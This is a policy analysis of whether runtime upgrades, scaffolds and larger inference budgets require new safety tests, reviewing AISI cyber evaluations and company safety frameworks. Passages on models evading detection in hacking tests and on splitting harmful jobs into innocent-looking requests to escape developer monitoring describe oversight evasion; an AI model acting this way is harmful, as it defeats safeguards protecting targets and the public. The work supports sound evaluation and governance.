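The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international limit on how much computation developers may use to train a model. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) asked whether developers could get round such a limit by using more computation at run time instead. The analysis came out of a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

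Ruiloba Portilla collected public test results for many models, mainly on four benchmarks of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. The analysis groups the results by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best scores in each group. In every release period with enough data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

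The analysis estimates how much extra computation at run time can make up for less computation in training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with a tenth as much computation as another needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude), according to Ruiloba Portilla. But the two token counts given for this comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14. Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training computation by a factor of 10 would require 10 to 100 times as much computation at run time.

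Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model trained with less computation is often smaller, and a smaller model needs less computation for each token, so the exchange may take less computation than the token counts suggest.

On these figures, run-time computation is a poor substitute for training. To make up for a thousandfold reduction in training at the rate of 25 to 1, a developer would need about 16,000 times as much computation per answer, and the levelling off suggests that even this would fail. A smaller gap is easier to close, partly because prices are falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give very different rates. At that rate, a 25-fold difference in cost would disappear in about nine months. But much of the fall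 comes from better models, so someone limited to an old model would not get the full benefit.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

AISI's and Ruiloba Portilla's token counts mostly measure different things. AISI allows millions of tokens for a single task, while Ruiloba Portilla's counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens would be only about 8,000 per question. AISI counts the text a model reads as well as what it writes, which raises its totals, but it was clearly testing much longer work.

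The methods differ too. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same model more tokens and measured how its score changed. Ruiloba Portilla mostly compared different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, so a curve may flatten partly because some models that use many tokens are not very good. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, an acknowledged gap.

AISI's "keeps rising" and Ruiloba Portilla's "diminishing returns" can describe the same curve. Suppose every doubling of the token budget adds five points. Gaining five points then takes an extra 1 million tokens when the budget is 1 million, but an extra 50 million when it is 50 million.

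According to both sources, a better model makes better use of extra tokens, at least on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more.

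Disagreement remains about long tasks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that, for a given amount of training, there is an upper limit to what run-time computation can add. This is plausible, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 support it. But AISI has often not reached this limit when testing strong models. All ten models it tested on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. A plateau at a few thousand tokens per question therefore does not show that a hacking agent will level off at a budget its users can afford.

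### What the harness adds

A different harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the model on a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation sensibly treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one better shows what Astra can do. The gain may not come entirely from better software, since a harness that manages memory well may also let the model work for longer.

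People outside the companies that train the leading models can build effective scaffolds too. One of them, Johan Land, scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system built around existing models, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% and within 12 points of the upgraded Deep Think. This comparison is looser than the one for Astra, because isolating the scaffold's effect would require comparing Land's system with the models inside it. Still, a developer can't assume that its own scaffold shows the most its model can do, because customers may build a better one after the release.

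### What higher scores do not show about danger

Most benchmarks contain no harmful tasks, so a higher score on one is only indirect evidence of danger. For instance, Deep Think beat the standard mode on abstract puzzles but not on hacking tasks.

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. That is usually true in a benchmark, but an attacker who fails 99 times against a real company may set off alarms or lose access. Software can check a hundred guesses at a password almost instantly, but checking a hundred laboratory procedures for making a biological weapon would take materials, equipment and a great deal of time. AISI suggests that extra computation may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Extra computation should therefore help more with hacking than with biological weapons work, although none of these studies measured its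 effect on weapons work.

Even the cyber ranges are easier than many real targets. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for actions that would raise an alert. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to respond to an attack, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to reach on their own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar gap between tests and real targets. Astra succeeded every time on two sets of individual hacking challenges, but only 52% of the time on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

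Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own (Help Net Security). Many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

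Low scores need just as much caution, because a test at a small budget can reveal a danger but can't rule out one that appears only at a larger budget. A model that fails a dangerous task at 2 million tokens may still succeed at 50 million. AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it expects that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human help could improve on them.

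## Does a runtime upgrade need its own safety tests?

A runtime upgrade needs new safety tests if it lets people do things that the tests of the underlying model did not cover. Noam Brown and Zvi Mowshowitz took different sides over Deep Think, but both accept something close to this. They disagree about how much the earlier tests should have covered, and so about whether a developer falls short when it releases the upgrade or when it releases the underlying model months earlier.

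### Brown's argument

Brown thought that Google's critics were "missing the point". In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that what a model can do depends on how much inference compute it gets. Anyone can buy more inference and build a scaffold that uses it, so outsiders could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's from models on sale. On this view, Deep Think added little danger, and the real failure was that developers had tested and described their earlier models without showing how capability rises with spending.

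Brown's starting claim is true of hacking and mathematics, but much less true of tasks such as medical advice. His claim about outsiders was wrong for Deep Think, which contained the then-unreleased Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Google had not yet revealed this when he wrote. His argument still matters for upgrades that don't change the model itself.

Even then, it does not excuse a developer from testing. If Google should have tested the base model with large inference budgets in November but did not, those tests were still missing in February, and a new product that uses a lot of inference compute made them more urgent. Brown's reassurance about the release applied only if developers routinely measured capability at high budgets, and by his account they did not.

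### What Brown would have developers do

Most safety frameworks date from around 2023, when developers had little reason to specify a testing budget because older models gained little from a larger one. Brown told the podcast No Priors, in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), that GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Newer models can do much more with a larger budget, but he said that most companies' policies still do not specify what budget to test them with.

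In slides for a Stanford course, *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown says a safety test usually costs under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million, 100,000 times as much. Testing on such a small budget can also miss what attackers with far less money than a state could do. When GPT-6.2 Astra attacked AISI's hardest simulated network, the median cost was $168 per attempt, so a $100 limit would have cut off at least half of its successful attacks.

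Brown mainly recommends plotting performance against inference compute instead of publishing one score. If a developer must give a single score, it should fix the budget in tokens, money or time. In February he suggested asking what a model could do with $1,000 of inference and a really good scaffold.

Brown considers it impractical to let the model run until it stops improving, since the newest models, with a reasonable scaffold, can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. In his talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), he asked for frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use", which leaves open how much compute is realistic. *Position*, a paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests asking what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A test for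 misuse by a lone amateur might then stop at a few thousand dollars, and a test for misuse by a state would have to go much higher.

Nobody can run every test at $10 million, so Brown also proposes that developers measure performance up to a budget they can afford and extrapolate from there. He told No Priors that AISI's results improve along a visible slope up to 100 million tokens. He added that little research exists on how to extrapolate this way, and suggested that academics study it.

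Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is especially promising for gains from extra inference, where researchers have begun to find regular patterns, and less promising for gains from new scaffolds. But they write that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on forecasts.

A forecast also depends on what the developer measures. No model finished AISI's The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so anyone projecting the completion rate from those budgets would have forecast zero at any larger budget. Counting the steps completed would have given some warning.

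A larger budget cannot solve every testing problem. In the Stanford slides, Brown imagines models that work on one task for months, and writes that the only way to know for sure what such a model would do after a month is to run it for a month. Running copies in parallel would not shorten the test much if each step depends on the one before. Sarah Guo, who interviewed him for No Priors, pointed out that companies now sometimes release models weeks apart, so a developer might replace a model before it had finished testing it. The developer could limit runs to the length it had tested, but customers could get around the limit by having the model save notes and continue in a new run.

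Brown argues that testing at a high budget gives society time to prepare for capabilities that will soon be cheap. His example is a capability that costs $1 million today and might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimated a 73-fold annual fall for one index of benchmarks, which would lower the price only to about $14,000. Even that would bring the capability within reach of many more people, and a test result stated in dollars would quickly go out of date.

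### Mowshowitz's dilemma

When Mowshowitz replied to Brown, he too believed that Google had only added a better scaffold to Gemini 3 Pro. He wrote that if Google's scaffold was not appreciably better than what users could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one when it first released the model, and other companies should test Claude and ChatGPT in the same way. If it was appreciably better, he wrote, it needed its own tests.

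This accepts most of what Brown says but still requires Google to run a test, unless Google can show that it already tested Gemini 3 Pro with an equally good scaffold and an equally large budget. Showing that its scaffold was ordinary would not be enough, because Google should then have run the test in November.

The dilemma should not arise for every small change. Companies adjust scaffolds constantly, and Goemans and colleagues note that most systems built on leading models do not make them meaningfully more capable. Mowshowitz limited his conclusion to upgrades with "improvements of this magnitude". A developer could use a quick, cheap comparison to check whether a new scaffold makes a large difference, and run the full set of dangerous-capability tests only if it does.

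Mowshowitz also argued that packaging matters even if the scaffold is nothing special. Much of the difficulty of using more inference is working out how to do it. A product that sells $1,000 worth of well-organised inference for $1,000 removes that obstacle for a malicious user, or for an AI agent calling a stronger system. He thinks companies' safety claims depend largely on several such imperfect barriers, including how few people know how to do the dangerous thing.

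Brown acknowledged this effect for casual users but gave it little weight. How much it should count depends on which attackers a safety framework covers. The attackers with low to medium resources in Google's weapons assessment may have $1,000 but not know how to coordinate 50 copies of a model. Packaging could help them succeed where they would otherwise fail, even though it doesn't raise the most an expert can get from the model. A framework that covers only expert teams could reasonably leave packaging out.

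Packaging may also make misuse easier to stop. When a mode runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the whole task and block it, whereas someone with a home-made scaffold can split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. This is a reason to test the mode together with its safeguards, since the mode adds both capability and control.

### How easily can outsiders copy a scaffold?

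Brown has to assume that outsiders can buy the same base model, that they know or can work out a good scaffold, and that the model can make use of the extra money. Both options in Mowshowitz's dilemma lead to a test, however easy copying is. But his point about packaging does depend on how easy copying is, because it assumes that some dangerous people have the money but lack the skill, and that nobody has already given them a free, ready-made scaffold.

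Skilled outsiders can build strong scaffolds, as Johan Land did for ARC-AGI-2. Goemans and colleagues give more worrying examples. In autumn 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a model tools such as a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Many outside teams have since built automated systems for finding such flaws. Small models can benefit too, as when the open model Qwen3-4B matched OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using a new method of combining its own answers.

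But simple scaffolds soon stop helping. In an early example from Brown's Stanford slides, Google's Minerva model answered a set of mathematics problems many times and took the most common answer to each. Its score rose from 33.6% to 50.3%, but this method stops producing gains before 100 samples. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference can't pass, and that getting beyond it takes substantial work by researchers. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it.

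The two kinds of evidence are consistent if scaffolds are hard to copy at first and easy to copy later. Goemans and colleagues write that once people know how to build a scaffold, it spreads freely, unlike a proprietary model. A developer that launches a new and much better scaffold therefore cannot claim that outsiders already had its capabilities, though that claim may well be true a year later.

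Mowshowitz's dilemma leaves out scaffolds that did not exist when the developer tested the base model. In that case, the developer did nothing wrong at the time, but its results are now out of date. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, and reassess models already on sale when one appears. Under that approach, an outsider's scaffold could trigger new tests, just as the company's own upgrade could.

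The same paper goes further for companies' own releases, suggesting that a developer's internal policies might require additional review when it deploys a model with extended reasoning. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and it was published less than four months after Google reportedly said that its framework required nothing for Deep Think. The paper is a research proposal, not company policy, but it shows that some people at Google had considered the idea.

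The paper also answers the objection that testing the model is enough because the base model limits what any scaffold can achieve. It accepts this limit but raises the concern that cheap improvements let more people do something dangerous, even if the maximum capability stays the same.

### Rules based on inference budgets

Ord looked at what extra inference means for regulators, many of whose rules single out models by the amount of computation used in training. The Forethought essay gives a rough formula in which every tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

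Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 calculations and given 10,000 times the usual inference gains the equivalent of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It should perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 calculations, but a rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 would not cover it. Ruiloba Portilla's later estimate, that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference make up for one of training, gives the same rate of about 0.7. The formula only works below the plateau, so it can't predict performance with unlimited spending.

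Ord wrote that simply adding inference to the threshold is difficult because existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, while one that counted inference would have to identify dangerous uses of an object. This is a real problem for a model that thousands of customers run in their own ways, but a much smaller one for a mode such as Deep Think, because the developer chooses the scaffold and the budget and sells the result as a product.

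In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. The October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), argues for keeping them, since the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training. But Ord wants regulators to consider inference too whenever a company serves a model with a large inference budget or users could run it with one. Together, these conditions cover Mowshowitz's case and Brown's. Ord also suggests relying more on tests of what models can do with significant inference budgets.

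He adds that even modes too expensive for ordinary use are a reason to worry, because somebody who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks. A price of $10,000 per task would deter most customers but might not deter that person.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at ICML 2026, proposes more specific rules. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can select for each call to the model, and support this with signed technical specifications and logs that an auditor could check. They would also run dangerous-capability tests at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, although the records would be useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its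 answer.

One weakness is that the declared budget applies to a single call. *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, a conversation between Brown and the researcher Francois Chaubard published by The Transcript Desk, gives the example of a company that caps its model at $10 of inference. A user who links 100 such calls has a $1,000 system, and one who links 100,000 has a $1 million system. Caparelli Piochi recognises that one agent can make hundreds of calls for a single task. A budget for the whole task would therefore be a better basis for testing, although the developer can enforce one only inside its own products.

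Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder still. The person running the model sets the budget, so the developer has no maximum to declare. Caparelli Piochi proposes that the developer disclose information in the model card instead. That could tell users how far the tests went, but it could not stop anyone from running the model beyond that point. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI at run time and judged that working commercial technology already existed for 15. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and Ansari treats use on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

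Brown's argument is most convincing for open-weight models. After release, the developer cannot withdraw the weights or add a safeguard when someone invents a better scaffold, so it needs to test the model before release, with large budgets and the best scaffolds it can find.

### A model tested at $100, then sold at $50, $1,000 or $10,000

In a hypothetical example, a developer has tested a model on dangerous hacking tasks, spending up to $100 on each. The model solved 10% of them with $1 per task, 20% with $10 and 30% with $100. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once the model can solve 45%. If the pattern continues, the model will solve 40% with $1,000 per task, 45% with about $3,200 and 50% with $10,000.

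The developer now sells a mode that spends more effort on each task. Applied to this case, the proposals lead to the following requirements:

| Mode spends | Brown | Mowshowitz | Caparelli Piochi |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | No new test, since the existing curve covers it | No new test unless the scaffold is appreciably better than the one in the old tests | No new test |
| $1,000 | Measure or project the curve to $1,000, as the developer should have done for the base model | Test, whether the scaffold is ordinary or new | Test at $1,000 |
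| $10,000 | Project the curve to $10,000, and check it where affordable | Test, whether the scaffold is ordinary or new | Test at $10,000 |

A price of $50 per task is reassuring, but the scaffold could still cause problems. If it were twice as cost-efficient as the old one, the model would reach 30%, a level the developer has already seen. It would have to be about 63 times as efficient for the model to reach 45%. The developer has little excuse not to check for this, since running 100 tasks costs $5,000. Mowshowitz's point about packaging could still matter if the original verdict relied on attackers being unable to build a scaffold.

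At $1,000 a task, everyone wants evidence that the developer does not have, and they disagree mainly about when the developer should have gathered it. The projection of 40% is too close to the 45% threshold to settle the matter, since a scaffold only about three times as efficient would push the model past it. Running 100 tasks once each would cost $100,000 and leave a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. The developer would need to run each task several times to be reasonably sure.

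Brown's projection and Caparelli Piochi's full test differ most for the $10,000 mode. A full run of 100 tasks would cost $1 million, which a large company could afford, though not for every update. Running 20 tasks would cost $200,000, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. But the projection already puts the model above the threshold, which is reason enough to add safeguards before selling the mode. A projection of 35% would have been a poor reason to leave them out, because a projection can miss a sudden jump or a better scaffold. Until forecasting improves, developers can reasonably use projections to justify more caution, but not less.

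Brown's argument also implies that if outsiders can build the same $10,000 system from the base model, safeguards on the new mode alone will not be enough. The developer must also reconsider whether the base model, which is already on sale, is safe.

### Testing and publishing are separate duties

A developer tests to decide whether a product is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. An old test can serve that purpose if it covered the new budget and an equally good scaffold. Publishing serves people outside the company, who learn nothing from a test they cannot see. In February, Google may have met its duty to test, since it reportedly ran extra tests, but on the day of release it had not met its duty to publish.

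Brown's argument is no defence on this second point, because his remedy is a form of disclosure. If a company has published a curve for budgets up to $10,000, it can launch a $1,000 mode with a short note referring readers to the curve. But companies commonly publish one score without stating the budget, which gives readers no way to work out what the new mode can do.

In the invented example, the developer would need to publish only a brief notice for the $50 mode. The notice would name the base model, the maximum budget and any difference in the scaffold, and explain why the old results still apply. For the $1,000 mode, the developer should publish the new results by the day of release. For the $10,000 mode, it should also explain how it made its projection and which runs it used to check that projection, so others can judge how far to trust the figure.

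Goemans and colleagues want developers to issue detailed model cards that explain the limits of their tests, partly to help businesses that build systems on top of a model. If a card shows that the developer tested only up to $100 per task, a business about to sell an agent that spends $1,000 per task can see that it needs to run its own tests.

Developers have a good reason not to publish a detailed description of a dangerous scaffold. Scaffolds are easy to copy once people know how they work, so the description could help the attackers whom the tests are meant to guard against. A developer can still publish the budget and the scores, and let outside auditors examine the scaffold in private.

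## What have the companies promised to test and publish?

The leading AI companies have promised governments that they will test new models and publish the results. The companies' own safety frameworks describe testing in more detail but commit them to less publication. Few of these promises deal directly with an upgrade that makes a released model more capable at run time, so whether they cover one depends largely on what counts as a "model", a "version" or a "system".

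### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Most system cards now follow roughly this outline. Companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

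The pledge covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models at that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers almost every major model released since then. If it means the time of each release, the pledge covers a model only when it is more powerful than every other model on the market, and a company that is always in second place never has to publish a report.

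On the first reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside the upgraded Deep Think, was clearly in scope. On the second, the answer depends on how its large gains on puzzles and mathematics weigh against its tiny gain on questions with images, and on how it compares with rival models. A pure runtime upgrade is harder to include on either reading, because the companies tied their reports to releases of new models, even though they promised to report "model or system capabilities" and to consider tool use when they attack their own models in tests.

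The pledge also sets no deadline for a report. Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro later in February 2026, so it could argue that it had kept its promise, although slowly. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the pledge weakens as new laws take effect.

Sixteen companies, including xAI, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess the risks of a frontier "model or system" before deploying it, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

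Deep Think fits this definition much more easily than the 2023 one. A powerful mode counts as a system even if its weights are old, and it only has to match the best models rather than beat them. Under the Seoul commitments, Google should therefore have assessed Deep Think before releasing it, regardless of what had changed inside the model.

However, the Seoul text is vaguer about publication than the White House one. The companies agreed to report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses publicly, as one of several current best practices, but they did not promise a report for each release. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the other commitments, except for information that would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides when the exception applies.

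The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Critics have also accused companies of breaking other parts of the two pledges, but the wording makes many breaches hard to prove.

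### The framework Google had in February 2026

Google released the upgraded Deep Think under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In it, Google promised to assess the risks of every new frontier model at its first external deployment. It also promised to assess later versions that had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", reasoning that such changes could alter the model's risks or undermine the case for accepting them.

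This makes it hard to defend Google's reported position that the framework required nothing for Deep Think. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was a new model, Deep Think was its first external deployment. If it was a later version of Gemini 3 Pro, its much higher score on ARC-AGI-2 looks very much like a material increase in performance.

Google might reply that a mode is not a version of a model. That argument would be reasonable for a new scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro, but weak for a product with a different model inside. Its better argument is that version 3.0 of the framework lets it skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". If Google had already assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think switched on, it did not need to do so again, but the framework's requirement still applied and Google had met it.

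Version 3.0 also had a gap for older models. Google promised to keep reassessing new versions of a model only until it retired that model or deployed a more capable one. Suppose Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro and then sold a much stronger mode built on Gemini 3 Pro. Read literally, the framework would not have required Google to assess that mode, even if it outperformed the newer model.

### What changed in version 3.1

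Google published version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026, two months after the Deep Think release. The passage on later versions no longer stops at the release of a more capable model. But it now sets two conditions for a new "critical capability assessment", which is Google's term for judging how close a model is to its danger levels:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
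2. Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

The second condition is new in version 3.1. Version 3.0 gave the same idea only as Google's reason for reassessing a model whenever its capabilities rose materially, but a material rise is no longer enough by itself. Suppose an update doubles a model's score in mathematics, and Google believes the improvement has no bearing on weapons, hacking or its other risk areas. Version 3.1 does not call for a new assessment in this case, whereas version 3.0 did by default, although Google could have decided that the old one was still appropriate.

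The timing suggests a connection with Deep Think, but the framework's list of changes does not mention one. The list includes "more detail on our risk management process" but does not single out the new condition.

There is a good case for the condition, because full tests take experts and time, and many improvements have nothing to do with severe risks. But Google has to judge whether an improvement matters for safety before it has run the tests that would show this. Version 3.1 partly addresses this problem by allowing Google to first run "light-weight" versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the relevant levels. This quick check is sensible, but Google does not commit to running it.

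Deep Think shows why the check should be routine. Google could now argue that the upgrade did not meet the second condition, but only because it ran the tests. Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, so before testing there was little reason to assume that a much stronger successor would be safe.

### When does Google look for a change?

Under version 3.0, Google evaluated models for increases in capability at various moments, "for example" when a round of training ended. Version 3.1 specifies that Google checks for material changes on various checkpoints, which are saved states of a model's weights, "upon the completion of a post-training run". Post-training is the further training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text.

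A pure runtime upgrade involves no post-training and produces no new checkpoint. If Google doubled the number of parallel attempts in Deep Think or connected it to a new tool, this procedure would not trigger a check. Google could still choose to run one, since the framework says that Google manages risk "as appropriate" before and after deployment, and the glossary says that the checks "typically" follow post-training. The February upgrade most likely involved further training, which does trigger a check.

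Missed checks also weaken the buffer that the alert thresholds provide. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the alert threshold is 50, the critical level is 70 and a model scores 45. Two runtime upgrades then add 15 points each. The model now scores 75, above the critical level, but if neither upgrade led to an assessment, Google's last result is still 45, below the alert threshold.

Version 3.1 does protect against a similar problem, where small training updates add up to a large change. Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the version immediately before it. If five updates follow a full assessment and each improves performance by 8%, no single step looks large, but the total gain is 47%. Google would measure the whole gain because it would compare the fifth version with the original.

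### Testing the base model with more computation

Google's framework addresses runtime gains mainly through how it tests the underlying model. In version 3.0, Google said it tried to give models "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" in its tests, to assess the systems people would probably build with them. In version 3.1, Google added inference compute to that list and said that what it gives a model depends on the specific threats it has identified.

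This is close to what Noam Brown recommends, and a company that does it well has much less need for a separate trigger.

Google doesn't say what amount is "appropriate", though, or promise to publish the amount it used. McFadyen and colleagues could not find that amount in Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The framework itself gives a good reason for doubt. In both versions, Google accepts that others may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the model's risks, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does.

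### Google's framework does not promise a model card

Google makes the same limited promises about disclosure in both versions. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities where this would help to make frontier AI safe. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. Google may also consider telling other outside organisations.

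This section of the framework does not commit Google to telling the public anything about a model, whether harmless or dangerous. Google may not have to tell governments about a dangerous model either, if it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. Google DeepMind states on its website that full results appear in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. That describes what the company usually does, but the framework does not commit it to doing so. Critics who want to hold Google to a public promise have to rely on the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

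### What the other companies have promised

The table compares Google's current rules with those of its main competitors. For Meta and xAI, it includes only what they promised in Seoul, though both have also published their own frameworks, according to METR.

| Company | What leads to a new assessment | What leads to a new public document |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Nothing in the framework |
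| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | A fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements | Model cards, as part of the basic standard for deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (from July 2026) | A periodic report on all deployed models, or a significantly more capable model | A risk report every three to six months, and an analysis of any significantly more capable model |
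| OpenAI | A model's move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers | Reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch |
| Meta and xAI (Seoul commitments) | Deployment of a frontier model or system | Public reporting of capabilities and limitations, with no set timing |

### Anthropic's six-month clock

The clearest of these rules for runtime upgrades was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced. Anthropic promised to fully test any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model could meet this standard in two ways, and both applied to existing models as well as new ones.

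The first was a gain on automated tests equivalent to training with four times as much effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. By Toby Ord's rough rate, a model would need about seven times its usual inference to gain as much. But Anthropic defined the measure for a model's initial training, so it may not have counted run-time gains this way.

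The second was time. Anthropic would test again once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. These methods included better prompts and agent scaffolds, according to a footnote. Anthropic measured them by the calendar because it had no good way to estimate their effect. This was crude, but it meant a test would come due even if nobody had noticed a jump in capability. It could also delay testing. If Anthropic had released a powerful new scaffold one month after a full test, it could have waited five more months before testing again.

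Version 2.2 also called for tests with the resources a realistic attacker would have, including scaffolding, and for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. This version was still in force when Google released the new Deep Think. Anthropic replaced it twelve days later with version 3.0, a complete rewrite.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest found, took effect in July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its deployed models every three to six months, but has no six-month time limit for testing a particular model. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it also publishes an analysis of that model, which can appear in a system card. For models that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish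 the analysis after deciding that the risks are significantly greater.

This is stronger than Google's framework in one important way, because a large enough gain leads to a public document. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and it compares the new model with the most capable ones it has already analysed. A stronger mode for a mid-range model could therefore be a large improvement for its users and still not require a public document. The policy also refers to models, so it is unclear whether an analysed model with a better scaffold counts as a more capable model. If it doesn't, the new mode would not be covered until the next regular report.

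The policy also leaves out cyberattacks, the area where runtime gains are best documented. Anthropic requires these extra analyses for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It does report cybersecurity tests in its system cards, but the policy would not clearly require a new analysis for a runtime upgrade that mainly helped with hacking.

Anthropic has sometimes promised more than its policy required. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, according to its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two days before Google released Deep Think without a system card. Anthropic did so even though it had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold at which its policy required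 such a report.

### OpenAI's rules are changing

OpenAI set out its current approach in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company planned to publish two documents with each new model launch, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. This promise is clearer than any in Google's framework, but it is less clear what it requires when OpenAI launches a stronger mode of a model that already has both documents.

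In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting that framework, after its Astra model came close to the critical level in cybersecurity.

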